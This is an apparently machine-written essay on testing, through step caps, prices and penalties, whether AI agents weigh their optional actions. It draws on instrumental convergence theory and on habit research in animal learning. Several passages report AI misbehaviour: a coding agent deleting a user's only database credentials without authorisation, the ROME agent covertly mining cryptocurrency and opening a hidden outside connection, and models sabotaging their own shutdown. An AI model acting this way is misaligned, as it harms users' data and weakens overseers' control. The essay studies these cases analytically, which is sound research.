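# Cost and budget manipulations as tests of whether AI agents weigh extra actions

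## Extra actions by AI agents and why their cost matters

AI agents built on language models repair software, search the web and manage files with little step-by-step direction. They often do more than a task needs, such as repeating searches, running extra checks or changing things nobody asked them to change. One way to investigate why is to limit the number of actions or raise their cost, and see whether the extra ones stop.

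Suppose a developer asks such an agent to fix one failing test, a short piece of code that checks whether other code works. The agent searches the project for the function behind the failure, then repeats the search before opening the file. It corrects a wrong comparison and runs the test, which passes. It then checks which version of the programming language is installed, which doesn't affect the repair. Finally, it reformats an unrelated configuration file.

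An optional action is one an agent may take or skip while doing its task. The second search, the version check, rewriting the configuration file and running the test after the repair were all optional, but the test was sensible because an optional action can help. A surplus action is one the assigned task did not need. A redundant action is a surplus action inside the assigned scope, such as the second search or the version check. An out-of-scope action is a surplus action that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as rewriting the configuration file.

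Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, use permission to draw that last boundary. They call an operation "overeager" if the user's prompt did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place the researchers had already listed as sensitive. In one scenario, a user asks for a clean-up of a folder with five files, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deletes all five, including the only copy of the credentials for a live database. Because the clean-up succeeds, Qu and colleagues treat the problem as one of authorisation, not ability. Repeatedly searching ordinary project files does not meet their definition, even if it is wasteful.

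We learn little about why an agent took an action by classifying it as surplus. A version check that finds no mismatch may still have been reasonable to run if mismatched versions often break tests.

A language model takes in and produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a language-model agent in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model develops a plan, and a surrounding system carries out the plan automatically, with updates as results come back. Engineers call this surrounding system the harness. A tool call is a request the model makes through the harness, such as a search, a shell command or a file edit. Many harnesses also have a step limit, a maximum number of rounds of model output and tool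 result, after which the run ends whether or not the agent has finished.

Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the test passes in the end, a needless second search loses no points, and nothing in the training pushes the model to stop making it.

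### The instrumental convergence thesis

Extra actions waste tokens, which is an engineering nuisance, but they have drawn wider attention because some of them resemble a pattern that theorists described well before language-model agents existed. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in 2008, the AI researcher Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Two of these are the drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. Omohundro (2016) later illustrated the first with chess in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If a system's goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help it play better, it should try to get more resources. He thought the same logic held for almost any simple goal.

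Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, better cognition, better technology and resources. In Tarsney's paraphrase, an aim is convergent if an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue it. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file tax returns, for example, but nobody supposes they have a drive to do so.

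Omohundro's short statements of the thesis do not make clear whether the means must be worth their cost. The chess sentence requires only that resources help and leaves out what they cost to get. In a 2008 talk, published as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he likewise held that more space, time, matter and free energy serve almost all goals. But his agents take cost into account because they maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the same talk, he expected a self-improving system to remove its own irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds a "resource balance principle": a rational system divides a resource among its parts so that the last unit given to each adds the same amount to expected utility. If one more minute of searching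 would add less than one more minute of repair work, the minute should go to the repair, so such an agent has good reason to drop the second identical search.

Bostrom explicitly states the cost condition more than once. An agent may prefer less knowledge if knowledge takes time, effort or storage to acquire. The benefits of a better technology "must be weighed against its costs", including the cost of learning to use it. His case for unlimited resource acquisition relies on a forecast that mature technology will make extra resources available at very low cost. Agents without such technology may often find it not cost-effective to invest in getting more. He also gives the standard measure of the value of information: the expected value of the best decisions made with it minus the expected value of the best decisions made without it. Information that could not change any decision is therefore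 worth zero. Repeating an identical search over unchanged files comes close to this, provided the agent still has the first result, and is a loss at any positive cost.

One of Bostrom's footnotes describes behaviour much like that of present coding agents. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check again and again that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each test adds less than the one before, but the agent would keep testing forever as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. Endless checking is rational here only because it uses up nothing that matters to the agent.

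*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a small formal result with the same proviso. Let a policy $\pi$ be a rule for choosing actions, let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies open to an agent now, and let $\Pi_2$ be a larger set that becomes open once it has some new resource. Write $V(\pi \mid h)$ for the expected value of following $\pi$ after history $h$. Then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi \mid h) \;\ge\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi \mid h) \quad \text{if } \Pi_1 \subseteq \Pi_2,$$

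where "sup" stands for the best attainable value. More options cannot make the best attainable result worse. The result holds only if the old options keep their values and remain available at no additional cost, and it leaves open whether the new options add anything at all, or whether a trained agent would use them well.

For both Omohundro and Bostrom, then, the thesis concerns means that are worth their cost. This makes it testable to a degree. An agent that keeps gathering, checking and acquiring whatever the cost, long after these actions stop bringing benefits, is not behaving as either of them described.

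A means can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that a means is useful from the claim that an agent will pursue it, and argues that many statements of the thesis treat the first as if it implied the second. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because his other values count against it. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis and finds "at least an element of truth" in it. But he also proves that ranking an agent's options by how much power they confer often requires substantial knowledge of its final goals, which limits what the thesis can predict.

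### Surplus actions as evidence, and the rival explanations

An experimental agent called ROME provides the clearest case for reading surplus actions as early signs of instrumental convergence. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had found that ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during training. ROME had also opened a hidden connection from inside its system to an outside computer. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, no prompt had triggered these actions and the assigned task did not require them. Computing power and money are standard examples of convergent means, and ROME sought both without instructions. On a milder version of this reading, an agent that searches twice is gathering information, another of Bostrom's convergent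 means, and a more capable agent would gather more consequential things.

The thesis is about actions that are useful as means to a goal, so an action the task did not need is weak evidence for it. It is hard to say what goal ROME's mining would have served. Nobody varied the cost of the mining or what it could achieve, so the incident can't be used to tell whether ROME mined because it had weighed the benefits.

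A trained habit would produce the same outward behaviour. A habit here means a learned tendency to act a certain way in a certain situation, regardless of what the result is currently worth. If searching twice sometimes helped in training and never lost points, the model may now search twice because the situation resembles training. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which an agent that had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful also chopped as fast as it could in new environments, and deforested them. He points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, so it is unclear how far they apply to language models.

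The agent may instead have misread its instructions. It might take "Fix the failing test" to mean "leave this project in good order", and so treat tidying a configuration file as part of the job. Earlier findings support this explanation. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes experiments in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown while solving maths problems; a follow-up analysis traced much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions. Qu and colleagues found something similar with coding agents. When they deleted the part of the prompt that spelled out what the user consented to, Claude Code's rate of overeager runs rose from zero to 17.1 percent.

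The remaining rival explanation is that the agent misjudges what the action is worth. It weighs the second search but uses wrong estimates. For example, it may put the chance of finding something new at one in five when the chance is zero, or it may not know how much of its budget a search uses. Such an agent decides the way Bostrom's does, but its behavior looks like that of an agent acting out of habit.

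These explanations can be true together, even within one run. The repeated search might be habit and the rewritten file a misreading.

### Changing only the cost

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran an experiment that begins to distinguish between the explanations. They gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to keep a cloud service from slowing down for lack of budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team. The researchers ran one version in which the shortcut was permitted and useful, and another in which it was permitted but useless. Models took the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless, which is evidence that usefulness plays some part. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference to how often they took a forbidden shortcut. The researchers do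 not treat the behaviour as confirmation of the instrumental convergence thesis, because it does not show what goals, if any, the models were pursuing.

In a cost experiment, the researcher raises what an action costs, keeps the task, model, tools and instructions the same, and counts the optional actions again. The cost may be a cap, which is a limit on steps, tool calls, tokens or time after which the run stops or fails. It may also be a price, which is a stated charge for each action, or a penalty, which deducts points from the agent's score for a given action or outcome. The researcher can tell the agent about its cap, price or spending so far, or impose the cost silently. This disclosure matters because an agent cannot weigh a cost it has no means of noticing. If the agent was weighing its actions, it should run a second search less often as searches become more expensive. If it was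 acting from habit, the count should stay roughly the same. A misread instruction or a wrong estimate is harder to detect this way, because an agent that misunderstands its task or overrates its searches may still cut back when they cost more. A fall in extra actions is therefore evidence that the agent was weighing them, but much weaker evidence about why it was taking them.

This method suits redundant actions well, since nearly all the harm they do comes from the resources they use, but it suits out-of-scope actions badly. In the clean-up scenario, Claude Code needed only one short command to delete the credentials file, and the serious harm fell on the user, outside any budget of steps or tokens. An agent under a tight cap could search very sparingly and still delete the wrong files, so evidence about the first behaviour does not transfer to the second without a further argument.

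## How an agent that weighs its actions should respond to rising costs

An agent that weighs its actions takes an optional action if the expected gain is larger than the cost, and skips it otherwise. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, use this rule as their standard for when a language model ought to make a tool call. For tasks with a right answer, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, write the gain from a call as a difference between two probabilities:

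$$\text{VoI} = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{make the call}) - \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{skip it}).$$

VoI stands for value of information, and this is Bostrom's measure applied to a single call. The agent has to estimate both probabilities before it sees the result, so a call that turns out useless may still have been worth making.

### Five extra actions at different prices

Suppose the agent that fixes one failing test is scored out of 100 and can take five optional actions, each of which uses one tool call. Running the test after the repair raises the expected score by 12 points. Reading the code that calls the repaired function adds 6, looking through the file's change history adds 3, checking the language version adds 1, and repeating an identical search adds 0. These numbers are invented, and the gain from each action is assumed not to depend on which others the agent takes.

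Now deduct a price from the score for every extra action.

| Price per action | Actions taken by an agent that weighs | Its net gain | Net gain of an agent that always takes all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | −3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | −28 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | −53 |

At a price of 2, the version check costs more than it brings in, so the agent drops it along with the repeated search. At 5 it drops the change history too, at 10 it runs only the test, and at 15 it does nothing extra. An agent that ignores cost takes all five actions at every price and loses more as the price goes up.

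If actions are free, an agent that weighs its actions takes the four useful ones and has no reason to repeat the search or to avoid repeating it. So a repeated search at zero cost is not evidence that the agent fails to weigh its actions. The same is true of the endless checks made by Bostrom's paperclip maker.

In practice, some gains are negative, and an agent that weighs its actions would decline those actions even if they were free. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a model had to write a paragraph about "Sky Blue". Without a search, the model described the colour and received a full score for factual accuracy. With search results, which were mostly about football clubs, it wrote about the clubs instead and scored 0.58.

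Many other gains are close to zero. Liu and colleagues recorded 15,782 tool calls by an agent that answers questions about images, and asked the agent for its best answer just before and after each call. Of these calls, 11.8 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one and 9.9 percent turned a right answer into a wrong one. The other 78.3 percent left the answer unchanged, though some of them may have helped later on.

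How an agent should respond to a cost depends on what it knows about its own actions. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points. On these figures, an average call is worth about 1.9 points, so an agent that cannot tell the helpful calls from the harmful ones should stop making calls when each costs 2 points. An agent that can tell them apart should keep making the helpful ones at much higher costs.

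### Caps and shadow prices

A cap on extra calls does not lower the score, but each call leaves the agent one fewer for something else. If the run stops after two extra calls, an agent that weighs its actions uses them to run the test and read the calling code, which gains it 18 points. It would make the same choice without a cap if each call took between 3 and 6 points off the score.

Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price. Here, one more call would let the agent read the change history and gain 3 points, so it should give up at most 3 points for that call. With one call fewer, it would lose 6 points. Because actions come in whole units, the shadow price of this cap is a range, from 3 to 6 points.

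A short argument shows why prices and caps match. Let $g_i$ be the gain from action $i$, and let $S$ be the set of $K$ actions that the agent takes at price $p$. Since $S$ is the best choice at that price, any other set $T$ of $K$ actions satisfies

$$\sum_{i \in T} g_i - pK \;\le\; \sum_{i \in S} g_i - pK, \quad\text{so}\quad \sum_{i \in T} g_i \le \sum_{i \in S} g_i.$$

In other words, $S$ is also the best choice under a cap of $K$. Hugh Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) extends this result to almost any set of choices and any number of scarce resources. The result does not guarantee that every cap has a matching price. If two actions each add 6 points, for example, the agent takes both at any price below 6 and neither at any price above 6, so no price makes it take exactly one.

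Under a cap, the number of extra actions is a poor way to tell the two agents apart, because the run ends after two calls for both. They differ in which calls they make. If the agent that ignores cost takes its actions in random order, it gains 8.8 points on average instead of 18, and picks the best pair one time in ten. The count still helps if the agent knows about the cap but nothing enforces it. Wu and colleagues recorded how many calls each model tried to make, and credited it only with the gains from the first $K$.

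In some experiments, the price of an action serves only to cap how many times a model can take it. In the same study, the researchers gave models an imaginary $10,000 for 500 questions and varied the price of a search. At $100 a search, a model could afford 100 searches. Unspent money did not count towards the result, so a model had no reason to save any.

In the five-action example, the same arrangement would give the agent 10 points to spend on extra actions and make any leftover points worthless. At a price of 2, the agent that weighs its actions would then take four instead of three, because saving points no longer helps it. The agent that ignores cost would take five actions at a price of 2, two at 5, one at 10 and none at 15, only because its points are limited. Its count would fall almost exactly as the weighing agent's does.

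The economist Gary Becker made this argument about consumers in 1962. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, turns it into a simulation in which each shopper has 100 to spend on two goods and picks a combination at random. If a good costs $p$, the average shopper should buy $100/(2p)$ units, or 50 at a price of 1, 25 at 2, and 12.5 at 4. In Peck's run, the averages were 42.6, 22.7 and 14.5. They fell even though eight of the 14 shoppers he lists individually bought more at a higher price at least once.

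Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, take Becker's result to mean that many non-rational decision rules would produce the same falling curve, provided people have a limited budget. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six demand experiments that used Becker's random shopper as the rival hypothesis to rational choice. Researchers studying AI agents can likewise work out how an agent acting at random would fare under the same budget and check whether the real agent does better.

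### When to search and when to answer

Two kinds of experiment reduce the general rule to a threshold that researchers can calculate. In one kind, a model chooses whether to look something up. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave a model factual questions that it could answer from memory or after one search. A correct answer from memory earned 1 point, and a correct answer after a search earned only $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earned nothing. Let $p_0$ be the chance of a correct answer from memory and $p_1$ the chance after a search. The expected rewards are $p_0$ and $\gamma p_1$, so the model should search when

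$$\gamma\, p_1 \ge p_0.$$

A search multiplies the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma$, so a lower $\gamma$ means a larger penalty for searching. The model was right on 22.6 percent of the questions when it never searched and on 57.8 percent when it always did. Based on those averages, searching and answering from memory have the same expected reward at $\gamma = 0.226/0.578$, or about 0.39. At $\gamma = 0.5$, searching has an expected reward of 0.289, compared with 0.226 for answering from memory, so the model should search. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the expected reward for searching falls to 0.173, so the model should answer from memory.

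As before, the comparison is between the accuracy a search adds, $p_1 - p_0 = 0.352$, and the reward it loses, $(1-\gamma)p_1$, which is 0.289 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.405 at $\gamma = 0.3$.

The model should apply the rule to each question separately, using its chance of knowing that answer. Ding and colleagues varied the discount $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.65. A model with a 5 percent chance of answering from memory should search whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.09, which covers the whole range. At a 45 percent chance, the threshold rises to 0.78, so the model should not search anywhere in that range.

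In the other kind of experiment, a model decides whether to answer at all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducted a penalty of $\lambda$ for an error. If the model's confidence in its answer is $c$, the expected score from answering is $c - (1-c)\lambda$. This is at least zero when $c(1+\lambda) \ge \lambda$, so the model should answer when

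$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The confidence threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.8 for a penalty of 4, about 0.91 for 10 and about 0.99 for 100. A model that is 85 percent confident can expect to gain 0.70 points from answering at a penalty of 1 and 0.25 at a penalty of 4. At a penalty of 10 it can expect to lose 0.65 points, so it should abstain.

Wang and colleagues also measure how often a model's decisions agree with this rule, given the confidence the model states. This helps separate a failure to weigh costs from a wrong estimate. An overconfident model could follow the rule on every question and still lose points because its estimate $c$ is wrong. The measure depends on the stated confidence being close to the estimate that guides the model's decisions, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not be.

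### Marks of weighing

An agent that follows the rule should take fewer optional actions as costs rise, dropping the least valuable ones first. It should accept higher costs when the goal is worth more, and switch to lower-cost substitutes when the cost of one kind of action rises.

A drop in the number of actions as cost rises is the easiest of these to observe, but it is weak evidence of weighing because a limited budget can also cause it. The drop is more informative when the agent could have taken more actions. In the example where the price is subtracted from the score, the agent can take all five actions at a price of 10, so if it takes only one, the budget cannot be the reason.

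Selectivity means dropping the least valuable actions first, and measuring it requires knowing what each action was worth. Wu and colleagues ran every question with and without the tool and used the difference in score as the gain. They then scored each model's choices with normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure from search engine research. It ranks all the possible calls by their gain, adds up the ranks of the calls the model made, with less weight on later ones, and divides by the best attainable total. A score of 1 means the model chose exactly the most valuable calls.

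Other scores on this scale are harder to interpret. In the five-action example with a cap of two, choosing two actions at random scores 0.65 on average, so a score of 0.6 would be worse than chance. An agent that reads the change history and then repeats the search scores 0.48, although it captures only 3 of the 18 available points.

As costs rise, an agent that weighs its actions chooses which to keep by their value to its own score, regardless of whether the user permitted them. Suppose the user never authorised the agent to rewrite the configuration file, but doing so would raise its expected score by 6. The agent would drop the harmless version check at a cost of 2 but keep rewriting the file until the cost reached 6.

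The gain from each action scales with the value of the goal. If the repair is worth twice as much, the five gains become 24, 12, 6, 2 and 0, and at a price of 5 the agent should take three actions instead of two. An agent acting out of habit would not change its number of actions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a similar test by telling models that success was critical, and saw no effect.

Some designs cannot reveal this mark. In the search experiment, doubling the reward for a correct answer doubles both $\gamma p_1$ and $p_0$, so the decision stays the same. The reward does matter in the abstention experiment, where the threshold becomes $\lambda/(V+\lambda)$ if a correct answer earns $V$ points. At a penalty of 4, raising $V$ from 1 to 4 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5.

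Ding and colleagues built a second task in which an agent can substitute one action for another. The agent has to load a data file whose format it does not know. It can test one feature of the format, or guess and run its code. Each test multiplies the final reward by $d_u$ and each run multiplies it by $d_c = d_u^{\rho}$, so a larger $\rho$ makes a run reduce the reward more compared with a test. If $d_u$ is 0.8, a test takes away 20 percent of the reward whatever the value of $\rho$, while a run takes away 11 percent at $\rho = 0.5$ and 59 percent at $\rho = 4$.

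In a simplified case, one feature is unknown, its two possible values are equally likely, and a failed run reveals the right one. Running the code first has an expected reward of $0.5d_c + 0.5d_c^2$, and testing first has an expected reward of $d_u d_c$. With $d_u = 0.8$, running first is better when $d_c$ is above 0.6. Since $d_c$ is 0.64 at $\rho = 2$ and 0.41 at $\rho = 4$, an agent that weighs its actions should switch to testing first somewhere between those values of $\rho$.

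Peck describes a stricter check on substitution, known in economics as a compensated price change. Suppose an agent has 100 points to spend on searches at 2 points each and file reads at 1 point each, and it buys 25 searches and 50 reads. The researcher then doubles the price of a search and raises the budget to 150, which is exactly enough for the old combination. An agent with stable preferences that spends its whole budget should not buy more than 25 searches. Any combination with more searches that uses the whole new budget would have cost less than 100 at the old prices, so the agent could have bought it before and chose not to.

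An agent that picks at random along the new budget would buy more than 25 searches a third of the time. But even random choices would look consistent when averaged over enough runs, so the researcher has to check each run separately.

### Demand curves and elasticity

Plotting the amount of a behaviour against several levels of cost gives a dose-response curve. When the cost is a price, economists call this a demand curve. Behavioural economists draw demand curves for animals as well as people. For example, they vary the price of a drug for a rat by changing how many times it must press a lever to get a dose.

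Elasticity describes how strongly the amount responds to the price. The economist Alfred Marshall, who introduced the term, compared demand to a spring that stretches more or less under a given weight, according to the encyclopedia article *Demand and Supply*. He defined it as the proportionate change in quantity divided by the proportionate change in price:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta Q / Q}{\Delta C / C},$$

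where $Q$ is the quantity and $C$ the price. In the five-action example, the price doubles from 5 to 10 and the number of actions falls by half, from two to one, which gives an elasticity of −0.5. Economists call demand inelastic if the elasticity lies between 0 and −1, and elastic if the response is stronger than that.

Hursh and Silberberg proposed a widely used formula for the whole curve in *Economic Demand and Essential Value* (2008):

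$$\log_{10} Q = \log_{10} Q_0 + k\left(e^{-\alpha Q_0 C} - 1\right).$$

$Q_0$ is the amount consumed at a price of zero, $k$ sets how far consumption can fall, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls as the price rises. *The relative reinforcing efficacy of nicotine in an adolescent rat model* fits the formula to rats' nicotine intake, and a small $\alpha$ there indicates that the animals keep working for the drug as its price rises.

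Suppose an agent makes 20 searches when they are free, with $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. The formula gives 18.3 searches at a price of 1, 8.7 at a price of 10 and 1.1 at a price of 50. Elasticity is about −0.09 at a price of 1 and −0.75 at 10. It reaches −1 at a price of about 14.5, where total spending on searches is highest. Studies such as *Individual corticosterone response to intermittent swim stress predicts a shift*, which measured rats' demand for alcohol, report this price as $P_{\max}$.

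An AI agent can stop searching completely, but the Hursh–Silberberg curve levels off at $Q_0/10^k$, which is 0.2 searches in this example. The formula also uses the logarithm of the number of searches, which is undefined at zero. Newman and Ferrario, in *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption*, hold that a demand curve should be flat at first, then drop, and go to zero at high prices.

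An agent that weighs every action will still show a nearly flat curve for actions it values highly. Running the test after the repair is worth 12 points to the agent, so it runs the test at a price of 1, 5 or 11. If an experiment never charges more than 11, this agent looks the same as one that ignores cost. A flat curve is evidence against weighing only if the price went above what the action was worth to the agent.

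Averaging over tasks, by contrast, turns sharp thresholds into a smooth slope. For example, a model might have a 5, 15, 25 and 45 percent chance of answering four questions in the search experiment from memory, with accuracy after a search still at 57.8 percent. Each question has one value of the discount $\gamma$ below which the model should never search and above which it always should. Of the four questions, it should search on one at $\gamma = 0.1$, two at 0.3 and three at 0.5. This gradual slope does not show that the model responds gradually on any single question. It could equally come from a model that ignores its own knowledge and searches at random, but less often when $\gamma$ is lower. A researcher can tell the two apart by running the same question many times at each value of $\gamma$.

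An experiment with only two levels of cost cannot show the shape of a curve. At prices of 7 and 11, the agent in the five-action example takes one action both times and appears to ignore cost. At 0 and 15, it goes from four useful actions to none, but so would an agent that stopped taking extra actions as soon as they cost anything. The Hursh–Silberberg formula has three unknowns, so estimating them takes at least three prices, and checking whether the formula fits the data takes more. Ding and colleagues used four relative costs in the file task, and Wu and colleagues varied the share of questions on which a model's budget allowed a search from 1 to 100 percent.

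## What a habit of doing more predicts

The idea that a habit can persist regardless of what its result is currently worth comes from research on animal learning. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because it has pressed that lever hundreds of times before. To tell which, psychologists make the food less valuable to the rat. If the rat then presses less, they call the pressing goal-directed, and if it carries on as before, they call it habitual.

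### Two tests for habits

The standard test is outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981) used it on hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained the rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Next they returned all the rats to the lever but delivered no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about what pressing led to. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the control group. Follow-up tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

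The free food helps rule out a general loss of appetite as the explanation. Both groups had learned to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite should have slowed both. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains that the groups should differ in this way if the rats press because they know which food pressing brings.

After much longer training, rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Dickinson called this change "the development of behavioural autonomy" in the title of a 1985 paper.

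Contingency degradation leaves the reward alone and breaks its link with the action. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, measure the link as

$$\Delta P = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{no action}).$$

In the training phase, pressing a key brought coins 60 percent of the time and not pressing brought none, so $\Delta P$ was 0.6. In the test phase, pressing still brought coins 60 percent of the time, but not pressing brought them 90 percent of the time, so $\Delta P$ was −0.3. A person pressing out of habit would keep pressing, even though each press now lowered expected earnings.

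Both tests have counterparts for a coding agent. To devalue a search, a researcher can tell the agent that the folder it searches no longer affects the failing test. To degrade the contingency, the researcher can have the harness paste the search results into the agent's context whether or not it searches. The permitted but useless shortcut in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment was close to a devaluation test. The modest drop they found suggests the behaviour was not all habit.

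### Habits as stored values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain why a habit ignores devaluation. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $T(s,a,s')$ be the probability that doing so leads to situation $s'$. If the animal chooses as well as it can afterwards, then

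$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

At the end of the sequence, the value is simply what the reward is worth.

An animal can calculate the value of pressing a lever each time by working out that the press leads to a pellet and checking what a pellet is worth now. Daw and colleagues call this tree search. It can also store the value it learned from earlier presses and look it up, which they call caching. Suppose pressing always leads to a pellet and a pellet is worth 1. Both methods give the press a value of 1. If the pellet's worth drops to 0, tree search gives 0, but the stored value stays at 1 until the animal presses again and gets the unwanted pellet. Adams and Dickinson delivered no food during their test, so the animals could not update a stored value to reflect the pellet's new worth.

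Using a cached value takes almost no effort, while looking several steps ahead takes more effort and adds error at each step. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever method is more certain. In their simulations, tree search was more certain early in training, but caching eventually became more certain for the lever press, which was two steps away from the food. This did not happen for entering the food tray, which was one step away. It also did not happen when there were two actions with two different rewards, because each action then had less experience behind it. Rats show roughly the same pattern. This is a reason not to expect habits in everything AI agents do, since their tasks offer many actions and many outcomes.

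### The trouble with finding habits in people

Researchers have struggled to repeat the rat result in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one experiment, people pressed keys for popcorn and M&Ms, about 2,100 times over one day or 11,400 over three. The researchers then let them eat as much of one snack as they wanted. Both groups cut their pressing for that snack, by 1.1 presses per second after one day of training and 1.65 after three. Molinero and colleagues also failed using contingency degradation. In their first experiment, people pressed in about 90 percent of the available seconds during training and under 40 percent once waiting was better rewarded, and four times as much practice made no difference.

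Researchers have found habits in people with some newer methods. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. Other researchers have found that people respond habitually when forced to answer very quickly, although the same people respond according to the goal when they have more time. By analogy, an AI agent's habits might be easier to see when it acts without writing out its reasoning first, so a cost experiment that allows long reasoning before every tool call could miss them.

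People can also appear to act from habit because the devaluation failed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, replaced the snacks with money, so that pressing for the devalued reward lost money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly changed their behaviour. The other 36 changed it less and rated the devalued reward as more pleasant than the 71 did. People who misunderstood the instructions were also more likely to keep pressing. More people changed their behaviour after longer training, the opposite of what we would expect if training strengthened a habit. The researchers also reanalysed two earlier studies that had reported many habitual participants, and again found that people kept pressing more when the devaluation had worked less well on them.

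### What carries over to language models

For an agent that weighs its actions, putting a price on an action has the same effect as devaluation, which lowers the worth of the action's result. If a search would gain the agent 6 points, charging 5 is equivalent to cutting the gain to 1. In Daw and colleagues' equation, a price subtracts an amount from the right-hand side, and a value stored when actions were free does not include that subtraction. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a human test that resembles a price even more closely, in which people must complete larger and larger tasks to earn another reward of the same size.

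But rats and language models differ in what they can learn during the test. A rat penalized for each press can gradually lower the value it has stored for pressing, so it may press less because the habit itself is changing. A language model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during a run. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a model's reply depends only on its weights, the text in its context and a random draw. If a stated price makes a model search less, the price acts through the text the model has read. This rules out gradual relearning in the weights, but it does not establish that the model compared a gain with the price.

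Text in the context can also create a routine. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a game with ten buttons that paid different amounts, along with a record of earlier presses in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, picked the repeated button 96 percent of the time, even when it paid badly, while the 27-billion-parameter model picked it 14 percent of the time. An agent with this weakness might search a fourth time because its context already contains three searches. Starting a new run with an empty context would remove that routine but leave a habit stored in the weights.

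### How free steps in training could build the habit

Suppose a second search raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points in 5 percent of training tasks and does nothing in the rest. Averaged over all tasks, it adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the success rate. If searches carry no penalty, training that rewards success will favour searching twice, and a model that cannot tell which tasks benefit will learn to do it every time. If each search carried a penalty of more than 0.01 times the reward for success, always searching twice would score worse than always searching once.

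Training that doesn't penalize extra steps neither encourages nor discourages a second search that never helps. The model may have learned to do this earlier by imitating text. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this kind of imitation causes the small model's repeated button presses.

When steps are free during training, an agent that weighs extra actions and one that takes them out of habit can act the same way and get the same score, so the training does not favour weighing. Their behaviour differs only when someone introduces a cost.

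### What the habit should look like

An agent that takes extra actions out of habit, without weighing them, should take the same number regardless of their cost, giving a flat dose-response curve. It should also be as likely to keep a worthless repeated search as a useful check, however much the task is worth.

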